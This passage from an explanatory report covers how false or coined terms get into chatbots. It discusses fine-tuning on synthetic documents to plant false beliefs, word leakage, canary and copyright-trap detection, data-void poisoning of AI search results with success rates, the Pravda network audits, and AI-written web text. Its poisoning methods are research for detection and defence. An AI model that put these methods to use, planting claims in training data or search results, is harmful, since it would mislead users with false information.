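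"Belief" here refers to how a model behaves. The cake model recognised the false claim, giving the wrong temperature when asked, and also used it in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models kept most of the plausible claims after a warning that they had just trained on something false, and after a debate with a second model that argued against the claims. The gravity claim was less robust. The model used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

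The effect typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. That is far more than in Souly and colleagues' study, and one likely reason is that most of the claims contradicted something the model had already learned. False claims that the model rated as more probable beforehand generally took hold better. A model has no existing answer to unlearn when it meets an invented word for an invented disease, so it might need fewer documents, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test invented words.

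The researchers did test whether the source matters, using versions of the documents that attributed the claims to famous real people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to nobody. The attribution made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but this change also made the documents more generic.

The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed exactly which statements were false. Both versions weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims, such as the one about gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. Yet the model easily spotted the notice when the researchers showed it the same documents and asked whether they were trustworthy.

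The training procedure helps explain why a model can learn a false claim from text that warns against it. Training rewards the model for correctly predicting the next token, including the words of a false claim that follows a warning. Nothing in the procedure requires the model to apply the warning in other conversations. Bixonimania's ignored disclaimers fit this pattern, although chatbots may have found the disease through search, in which case the full page, including the disclaimer, could have been in their input.

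Slocum and colleagues found one change that stopped the model from learning the false facts. They rewrote the documents as conversations and added an instruction to pretend that the facts were true. After training, with the instruction removed, the model no longer repeated the claims. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role and that its ordinary answers did not change. Putting the same instruction at the top of a normal document was less effective.

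All of these results come from fine-tuning on a single subject, with half of the training text about one claim. Even a heavily promoted term is a tiny part of a web corpus, so the results show that a disclaimer can fail, but not how often it fails in pretraining.

### Leakage into unrelated answers

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how a model uses a newly learned word in the wrong place, which they call priming. After training on a text in which vermilion is the colour of joy, a model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word to describe sand and human skin.

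They wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of Google's Gemini, 110 for each of twelve keywords. The keywords were colours, places, jobs and foods, such as "mauve", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis", and the texts ranged from plain facts to scrambled words. In a separate run for each text, the text took one of the eight places in a training batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. The researchers then gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability before and after:

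S_prime = average of P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)

A score of 1 means no change. Of the eight properties of the texts measured beforehand, the best predictor of leakage was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text. The word leaked when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and hardly leaked above that level. The pattern appeared in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

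To test whether surprise caused the leakage, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that had leaked most so that the wording led up to the keyword more gradually. The models still learned the original text, but leakage fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the weights reduced leakage even more, by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text. The researchers say they don't know why.

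Three exposures, 20 batches apart, were enough for the pattern to show. This doesn't mean that three web pages can contaminate a commercial model, because the new text made up an eighth of each batch in which it appeared. In Chang and colleagues' main experiment, a batch held 2,048 sequences.

By the 1-in-1,000 rule, a coined word should leak a great deal, because it is surprising in almost any text. However, all twelve keywords tested were existing words. The score is also a ratio, so a high score doesn't mean the word will appear often. If training raises the probability of "bixonimania" after some unrelated opening from one in a billion to one in a million, the score is 1,000, but users will still almost never see the word. Leakage of a claim about familiar things is probably a more visible problem.

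Slocum and colleagues saw that kind of leakage in written answers. One of their models had learned that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support for approval. It brought up the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy or writing a novel with a pharmaceutical salesperson in it. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training text made this less frequent. A real pretraining corpus is almost entirely other text, so a planted term should leak less there than in these experiments.

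In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about a single false fact also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones. They asked it whether various things were real or fictional, including real entities, famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names they had made up, such as "orrenite" and "the Ondari River". If this also happens outside fine-tuning, a model might call a made-up disease real without ever having seen its name.

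### Testing whether a model has learned a term

The simplest way to test whether a model learned a term in training is to ask about it with web search turned off. Its answer must then come from its weights, the question or other text in its input. As with the early answers about bixonimania, a specific figure from the planted text is much better evidence of learning than a vague description that could be guessed from the name alone.

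Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. If a model writes the term in 1% of its answers, researchers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so ten attempts without it are almost no evidence that the model never uses it. Switching off a chatbot's features may not remove all added text, since the company's software can still insert instructions or notes from earlier conversations. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model they can download and run on their own computers.

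When Sun and colleagues put one of their texts in the model's input instead of training on it, the link between surprise and leakage was much weaker. A term that keeps appearing in unrelated answers is therefore more likely to have come from training than from a search result, especially because a search on an unrelated question would rarely return the planted page.

A model from before the term was planted gives a baseline for a later one, but two commercial models differ in much more than their exposure to one term. The later model may be larger, or more willing to give a confident answer about anything. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem with their matched pairs, but only a developer, or a research group with a lot of computing power, can train such pairs. An easier safeguard is to ask both models about several other invented diseases that have never been published. If the later model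 calls those real too, its answer about bixonimania is no sign that it learned the word. Sutradhar and Roger's result is a good reason to include these extra diseases.

More sensitive tests look at probabilities and don't wait for the model to write anything. One method uses canary strings, unique pieces of text that a researcher puts into the corpus to see whether the model memorises them. In a 2019 study that Meeus and colleagues describe, Carlini and others used sentences such as "my credit card number is" followed by nine digits. The tester ranks the planted number against all the others that could have stood there, from most to least probable, and calculates its exposure:

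exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

Nine digits allow a billion possibilities. If the planted number ranks first among them, its exposure is about 30. If it ranks in the middle, as it would on average without memorisation, its exposure is 1. The same method would work for a coined word, by comparing it with a long list of equally strange words.

Copyright traps are planted sequences meant to show authors whether a developer has used their work. Mapmakers used to add streets that didn't exist, and a rival map with the same street was evidence of copying. Meeus and colleagues put one trap sequence into each of 7,500 out-of-copyright books. Partners then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens that included the books. Most of the traps were machine-written, and the rest were passages from the books. Each machine-written trap appeared between 1 and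 1,000 times in its book. Training used each trap twice, so the model was exposed 2,000 times to a trap that appeared 1,000 times.

They then compared how well the model and an unrelated model predicted each trap, and did the same for similar sequences that had never been in the corpus. The table gives the probability that the model's advantage over the unrelated model was larger for a machine-written trap than for one of the unseen sequences, where random guessing would give 0.5.

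| Length of trap | 1 repetition | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps with the most repetitions were reasonably detectable, and even those scored about 0.75. Among them, less predictable text was easier to detect, with scores rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable sequences to 0.8 for the least. Detection also improved steadily during training and was still improving at the end.

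These weak scores are consistent with the clear jumps seen by Chang and colleagues, who averaged over many test sentences and measured right after each exposure. Meeus and colleagues had to identify individual sequences at the end of a very long training run, in a small model that could have forgotten them by then.

Deduplication also removes exact repetitions if a developer applies it to passages. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes "fuzzy" traps as an alternative. A writer includes the original sequence once in a text, along with slightly altered versions of it, then tests the model on the original.

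A planted word is harder to detect with such tests than a trap because it may be only four tokens long. Even with 25-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the test scored only 0.557. But a planted word appears in many different sentences, each of which can be tested. Meeus and colleagues got somewhat better results for short traps when they gave the model the 100 tokens that came before them in the book. For 50-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the score rose from 0.627 to 0.685.

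## How a planted term reaches answers through live web search

Web search can bring a new term into a chatbot's answers without retraining. In one experiment published in October 2026, chatbots cited new posts about invented subjects within a day or two. This evidence covers the loop's collection through search and the model's output, but not republication or later training.

### From a web page to an answer

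A search engine can return only pages in its index, its stored copy of the web, so a crawler has to find a new page first. When a user asks a question, the chatbot decides whether to search. If it does, it turns the question into one or more queries. The search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking program sorts them, and the model receives text from only a few. Its answer usually includes links.

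Most pages that a chatbot retrieves are never cited in its answers. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) examined logs of ChatGPT's searches on hard research questions and counted 229 pages that ChatGPT cited and 9,358 that it retrieved but didn't cite.

The chance that a page reaches an answer is a product of the chances at each step:

P(in answer) = P(indexed) × P(search | indexed) × P(retrieved | search) × P(used | retrieved)

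If each of the four chances were 75%, the page would reach 32% of answers. A new term mostly raises the last two chances, because the page has few competitors.

Someone reading a page of search results can see when the results all come from obscure blogs. A chatbot's answer hides most of that information, so a claim from a single unknown site can read much like one from a medical textbook.

### Data voids

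In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) describe search terms for which relevant information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Their example of a harmless void is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was mostly automatic listings from weather and property sites. Hardly anyone searched for the place, so a single new page could easily have reached the top of the results.

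A newly coined word has even fewer competing search results at first. Before March 2024, there was nothing to find in a search for "bixonimania", and for a while afterwards the planted posts were the only exact matches. A new page about sore eyes, however, has to compete with a huge number of medical pages.

Companies have long chosen brand names that nobody else uses, partly for this reason. Manipulators, by contrast, built up a body of material around a new term and didn't try to draw people to a single website, according to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*. The first version of Golebiewski and boyd's typology had no separate category for this, but the 2019 version included "strategic new terms" as one of five types (Nieman Lab, 2019).

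The advantage depends on the user typing the term. Most of the evidence on live search therefore shows whether models recognize the term, and reveals little about whether they use it unprompted.

### One page in an empty search

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested data voids by inventing 56 claims on subjects where ChatGPT could find little or nothing, and publishing one web page for each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 responses. They counted a response as a success if it cited the page, used the page's content without linking to it, or listed the page among its sources.

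The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a citation. Pages on low-visibility hosts, which were new sites that search engines had to discover, never appeared. On medium- and high-visibility hosts, the planted page appeared in 42.3% of responses.

The experiment covered five kinds of void, adapted from Golebiewski and boyd's later typology. These are the totals over all hosts:

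| Kind of void | Example | Responses containing the page |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are all red | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| New term | "Mandate Skew Index", the gap between a party's votes and its power | 33 of 99 (33%) |
| Outdated term | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, with a new meaning | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| Renamed concept | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | 29 of 108 (27%) |
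| Conspiracy question | Governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas | 19 of 99 (19%) |

New terms did about as well as the average. After adjusting for the host and other factors, Guerra and colleagues estimated that the odds of success for new terms were 1.19 times the average (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 1.8). Breaking news did clearly better than average, and conspiracy questions did clearly worse. The researchers suggest this is because search engines favour recent pages and loaded questions trigger the chatbots' safeguards, but they didn't test either explanation.

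Somewhat surprisingly, new terms had no clear advantage. One likely reason is that most of them were phrases made of ordinary words. A search for "Algorithmic Layoff Tax" can turn up real proposals to tax automation, and the page for that term appeared in only two of nine responses, compared with seven of nine for "Mandate Skew Index". The hosts also differed. Three of the eleven new terms were on low-visibility sites, and the other eight appeared in 46% of responses. A nonsense word like bixonimania might do better than any of these, but the experiment can't show that.

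Differences between individual voids accounted for 37% of the variation that the measured factors did not explain. So even with the same kind of void, host and chatbot, some claims reached answers much more easily than others, and nobody knows why.

Neither the choice of chatbot nor the tone of the question made a reliable difference to the overall rate. Of the 149 responses that cited or used planted content, 40 (26.8%) included a caution, such as "unverified". The other 109, about 22% of all 504 responses, gave no warning. Tone did affect how often these cautions appeared, with a share of 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones.

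Every question contained the planted wording, so these rates apply to people who already have it in mind. Each void had only one page, though, and a campaign with many pages might achieve higher rates.

### Ten invented topics on ten platforms

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tracked ten invented topics from the day of publication on ten AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity and the Chinese services Doubao and DeepSeek. For each topic, they published three posts, then asked every platform three questions a day for a week. Each post contained invented names or figures as markers to show whether an answer had used its content.

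Of the 2,100 responses, 32.4% cited one of the posts and 28.8% contained a marker. The topics varied a great deal:

| Invented topic | Cited a post | Contained a marker | Platforms citing a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 of 10 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 of 10 |
| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 of 10 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 of 10 |
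| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 of 10 |
| TV show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 of 10 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 of 10 |
| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 of 10 |
| Aroma storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |

The platforms seem to have misread the name of the aroma storage box and searched for something else. Even a new term can fail if the search software mistakes it for a familiar one.

DeepSeek cited none of the ten topics. In a wider survey of 17,211 citations from the ten platforms, Liu and colleagues found that each platform relied on a different part of the web, which helps explain why platforms differ so much. Wenxin, the AI service of the Chinese company Baidu, took 70.8% of its citations from 20 sites, while DeepSeek took 20.5% from its top 20. One platform may almost never cite a post on a site that another cites constantly.

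An AI system can also cite a page without using what it says. In an earlier round, the researchers posted about an invented "Cactus Gravity Protocol" for spacecraft fuel tanks. After Grok first cited the material, it did so in 94% of its responses and included a marker in 53%. Perplexity cited it in 37% and never included a marker.

The same round included a set of posts on a subject that people already write about. They argued that AI will replace junior programmers and supported this with invented statistics. After a platform first cited these posts, it cited them in 19% of responses on average and included a marker in 3.5%. The figures for the Cactus Gravity Protocol were 63% and 32%. The difference is consistent with existing pages crowding out planted ones, although the two subjects also differ in other ways.

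The similarity between the overall rate of 32.4% and Guerra and colleagues' 31% means little, because Liu and colleagues used three posts per topic, chose sites that the platforms already cited often, and included the first days, when some platforms hadn't found the posts yet. Companies already sell this kind of placement. Neither experiment shows how often planted terms appear in ordinary conversations, since nobody knows how often people ask about them.

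### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, accused it of flooding the web to influence AI. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time.

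Their case rests partly on the sites having hardly any human readers. According to the full report, which the AI Incident Database reposted, one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The report also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Viginum, a French government agency, traces the network to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, so Dougan's remark is weak evidence of what the network's operators intended.

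In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued instead that chatbots cite Pravda when a question is so obscure that reliable sources haven't covered it. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four from Bern.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
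| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Linked to Pravda | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two audits' results are closer for links to Pravda than for false claims. Alyukov and colleagues found no such links in answers to their three questions on widely reported subjects, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. On their ten narrower questions, 34 of 320 responses (11%) linked to Pravda, close to NewsGuard's 12%.

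Differences in how the researchers asked questions and scored answers probably explain much of the gap in false claims. NewsGuard tested each of 15 claims with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues asked only for a yes or no with an explanation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caution. But trick prompts can't explain the whole gap, because four of the ten chatbots repeated a false story as fact when NewsGuard asked, "Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump?"

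NewsGuard's 33% measures how often chatbots repeated false claims that Pravda had spread, which could be much higher than the share Pravda caused. Even if all 56 responses with links to the network repeated the false claim, another 95 false answers had no visible link to it. Two of the ten chatbots don't show sources, and they could account for up to 90 of those. Pravda also copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot may have picked up the same claim from the original source.

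The data-void explanation has a similar weakness. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to Pravda. Those answers might have come from other pages, from training or from guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out guesswork but consider it unlikely because several chatbots made the same errors. Their evidence about links is better, but 28 of the 34 links came from Copilot, and the finding that general questions produced no links depends on only three questions.

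Flooding and data voids can work together. A data void can lead to a false answer only if somebody publishes the falsehood, and a network that publishes millions of articles will sometimes have the only page on a subject. Alyukov and colleagues argue that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But a network that floods the web can fill voids without targeting them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) combines the two ideas, describing possible attempts by hostile states to influence chatbots by targeting data voids.

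Based on the available numbers, Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that Pravda pages appear mainly in answers to narrow questions. Guerra and colleagues' experiment also supports the mechanism Alyukov and colleagues propose, since a single page was often enough without a flood. These findings don't show that the flooding was accidental, and neither audit was designed to measure intent.

### Search or training?

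NewsGuard also warns that Pravda could affect chatbots by saturating their training data. Its results can't show that this happened, because a link to a Pravda article is evidence that a search found the article, and the model's weights may contain nothing about it. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that the chatbots in the other audit could also search the web whenever their software triggered a search.

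An answer without a link doesn't prove that the model learned the content in training, either. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, Gemini used planted content five times without citing the page. The pages had been online for only 25 days, and the models tested were already available when the researchers posted them. Someone who didn't know those dates could easily have assumed the model had learned the uncited details in training.

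AI systems can keep citing a page for days after it is deleted. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues removed their posts after eleven days, and citations fell but didn't disappear. Four days later, Doubao was still citing the deleted material on the Cactus Gravity Protocol, probably from a stored copy. Researchers therefore need to turn search off when they test a model, even after the page is gone.

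### Filling the void and warning the user

Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages isn't enough, because new ones can take their place while the void remains. Somebody has to publish reliable pages for the search engine to return. Pravda's claims provide weak evidence for this. In NewsGuard's audit, six of the ten chatbots repeated a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that in an informal test in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected this story and the one about the burned effigy, with links to fact-checkers. By then, searches could return articles debunking the stories, though updates to the chatbots could also explain the change.

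Corrections have to be clear even in fragments. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, a false rumour spread online that the gunman belonged to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed the claim to "Far-Right Media", but search results cut it off before those words, so Newsweek seemed to be reporting the rumour as fact. A chatbot that takes only a short passage from a debunking article could likewise present a false claim as fact.

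Warnings are another partial remedy. Google already shows banners on some searches with few reliable results, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass such warnings on to chatbots. But search engines apply the banners inconsistently, and chatbots' own cautions can be too mild. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claim presented its pages as part of a set of "conflicting reports", which could lead a reader to think there were two credible sides.

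Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how much an answer relies on one site, give less weight to very recent posts by ordinary users, and tell readers when the sources are unusually new or come from only a few places. They haven't tested any of these measures. Limiting reliance on one site could make answers worse on specialised subjects, where a single site may have the best information. It could also make answers worse on new discoveries, since the first report of a real disease may be the only page that contains its name.

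## How model wording returns to the text that people and models read

Most chatbot answers stay in private conversations that crawlers can't reach. Other people and models can read an answer when somebody posts it online, pastes it into a paper, or repeats it in a podcast whose transcript ends up on the web. The evidence on these routes mainly covers republication, with only a little on later training. Most of it concerns words and names that models tend to use without anyone having planted them. The evidence for deliberately planted terms is limited to isolated cases, such as the citation of bixonimania in a medical journal.

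### How much of the web is AI text

About 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, according to the newest estimate, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

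All such estimates depend on detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of AI writing. Detectors miss some AI pages and flag some human ones. If a detector catches a share c of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of the human pages, and the true share of AI pages is p, then the share it flags is

q = cp + f(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 20% of all pages, the true share of AI pages is about 24%.

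Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors whose error rates could vary with a page's language and other features. They estimated false alarm rates from crawls before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and miss rates from texts of known origin. Their 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is very narrow for such a hard measurement, and it covers only the kinds of error they included. If the newest chatbots write in ways that the test texts don't represent, the true share could lie outside that interval.

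The 24% also includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. A new term on such a page may well have come from the person.

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. It appeared on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central 90% of domains, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. It was also more common on English-only pages (32.8%) than on pages with no English (17.0%), and on .com domains (29.5%) than on .gov or .edu (about 6%). In Guerra and colleagues' search experiment, chatbots never found planted pages on new, obscure hosts, so much of this text may matter more for training than for live search.

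Other researchers have looked at recent pages separately. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took the earliest saved copy of each page from the Internet Archive and tested its longest paragraph. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, reported the highest figure for AI-written text in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It ran 55,400 articles and list-style pieces through three detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

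| Estimate | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, old and new, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, old and new, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles and lists, newly published, early 2026 | about 50% |

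The share is higher among new pages because the web still holds many pages from before ChatGPT. Graphite counts only articles, which are easy to write with a chatbot. The Pew figure of 35% has a different limit. Pew Research Center explains in its notes on method that only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date that software can read, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web.

Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues found it on 33%, a difference that is harder to explain. Both used Common Crawl and a detector called Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, which were about 42% of the pages Common Crawl had captured, but counting all of those as human would lower their figure only to about 19%. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because only Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI pages that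 the detector missed. They also removed menus and other standard page text before testing, and leaving such text in can hide a few AI paragraphs.

Pew's check of its detector is inconclusive. Open Pangram agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but when most pages are human-written, two detectors will agree on most of them by chance. A measure that corrects for chance agreement gave 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

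It is also unclear whether growth is slowing. In Graphite's data, the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while in Visokay and colleagues' data, the AI share of all pages has grown faster than before. Both can be true if models are now writing more non-article pages, such as product pages, or if site owners are using them to rewrite old pages.

AI text also covers a narrower range of content. Dolezal and colleagues turned each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared pages in pairs. The average similarity was 33% higher among AI pages than among other pages. As the AI share rose from month to month, they found no significant rise in factual errors or in similarity of style.

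### Experts who never existed

Some model wording is distinctive enough to trace. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested which names models give to fictional experts. They sent each of nine releases of Anthropic's Claude 30 requests for a single expert, typically a short biography of, for example, a made-up marine biologist. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, named the expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. In another 30 requests, which asked for two experts, it often paired her with Marcus Chen.

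| Claude release, oldest first | Elena Vasquez as the single expert | Vasquez and Chen as the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

The name became less common, though not steadily. With 30 answers per release, many of the differences could be chance. A model that used the name 15% of the time could easily produce it twice in 30 answers (7%) or seven times (23%). The drop from Sonnet 4 to the later Sonnet releases is too large to be chance. Brzozowski and Chung believe Anthropic actively suppressed the name, but they have no evidence from inside the company, and a change in the training data could have had the same effect.

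Other companies' models repeat different names. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne for 93% of its single experts and often paired him with Lena Petrova. OpenAI's GPT models used Elara Voss in up to 23% of answers, with no regular partner. The name on a page is therefore a clue to which model wrote it. These models probably write the names far more often than the names occurred in their training data, but nobody outside the companies can count those occurrences to calculate the ratio, which is called feedback gain.

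People publish these names, perhaps often without noticing them. Brzozowski and Chung found Vasquez and Chen listed as the expert team on a website about volcanoes that had once been genuine. Vasquez also appeared on the staff page of a supposed clinic, whose portraits came from a stock-photo site. Real people have these names too, so the researchers looked for anyone with the same name, field and employer, and found nobody.

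Brzozowski and Chung made their largest find on Zenodo, an open archive run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives each upload a DOI, a permanent identifier that other databases can collect. They searched it for two journal titles that don't exist in Crossref, the main registry of journal articles, and found 1,655 records with invented publication details. The records were dated from 2020 to 2023, but the registration times, which uploaders can't change, showed that 99% were uploaded in March and April 2026, including 991 in March.

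Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author in this collection, although the search hadn't used her name. But she was on only 77 of the records, less than 5%, and Liam Chen, whose name wasn't one of the models' favourites in the tests, was on 74. The records are strong evidence of bulk fabrication but weaker evidence of how far Claude's favourite name has spread. By May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the records.

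On ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, the monthly number of pages that combined surnames from the models' lists started to surge in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026, while the number for a comparison set of ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11. Names from all three companies' models rose together, so a new release by one company can't explain the surge. More likely, people who produce fake papers had started using several models at once. Claude's newer Sonnet releases rarely wrote "Elena Vasquez" by then, so a name can evidently keep spreading in public text after the newest models have mostly dropped it.

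Elena Rodriguez, one of Claude's earlier favourite names, spread to other models. In a related project, Brzozowski and other colleagues examined models fine-tuned on text from Claude and recovered the name across five unrelated training subjects. This is evidence for the last step of the loop, from one model's output to another model's weights, but the synthetic text went straight into fine-tuning without passing through the public web.

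### Vegetative electron microscopy

An old scanning error produced a phrase that has been through more of the loop. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing, to two 1950s papers in the journal Bacteriological Reviews. The papers were printed in two columns, and the software that digitised them read straight across the page, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

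The phrase then appeared in English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues think this was a separate translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

To test whether models had learned the nonsense phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older GPT-2 and Google's BERT did not. In one example, GPT-3.5 assigned the phrase 2.2 times the probability of the next alternative. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Based on public information about the models' training data, Snoswell and colleagues identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

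That is plausible, since neither GPT-2 nor BERT trained on Common Crawl. But both are far smaller than GPT-3 and might not have memorised the phrase even if they had seen it. The test is also lenient, because a model that continues a memorised scan may still never use the phrase unprompted.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* gives another explanation for the phrase's spread through journals, which is that it was copied by paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake papers. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper and posted about it that November. Most of the other papers with the phrase had authors from Iran, and the 2022 paper matched a Farsi advertisement on the messaging service Telegram for places on its author list. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, combined the two explanations.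 He suggested that a model may have learned the phrase from a bad scan and written it into a text, which a network of fraudsters then plagiarised.

The dates suggest human error and copying, at least at first. The 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3. The chemist's post is from the month ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have written the paper, although GPT-3 was already available to developers. The mistranslation explanation also has good support, because the publisher MDPI changed "vegetative" to "scanning" when it corrected one of the papers.

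There is fairly good evidence that the phrase passed from public text into models. Models could also have contributed to the later journal papers, but no evidence yet links any of those papers to a chatbot's output.

When Retraction Watch asked the publisher Elsevier about a 2024 paper, a spokesperson said the journal's editor had accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about bacterial cellulose. This gave the phrase an official meaning it had not had before, until Elsevier issued a correction.

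A filter could remove the phrase from future corpora by deleting every page that contains it, but this would also delete the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

### Excess words in medical abstracts

Much more model wording gets into journals through ordinary editing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured it without a detector in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

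They took 15.1 million abstracts from the medical database PubMed and calculated the share that contained each word in each year. To get the expected share for 2024, q, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 in a straight line. They left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it. With p as the actual share in 2024, they used two measures of excess:

r = p / q and δ = p − q

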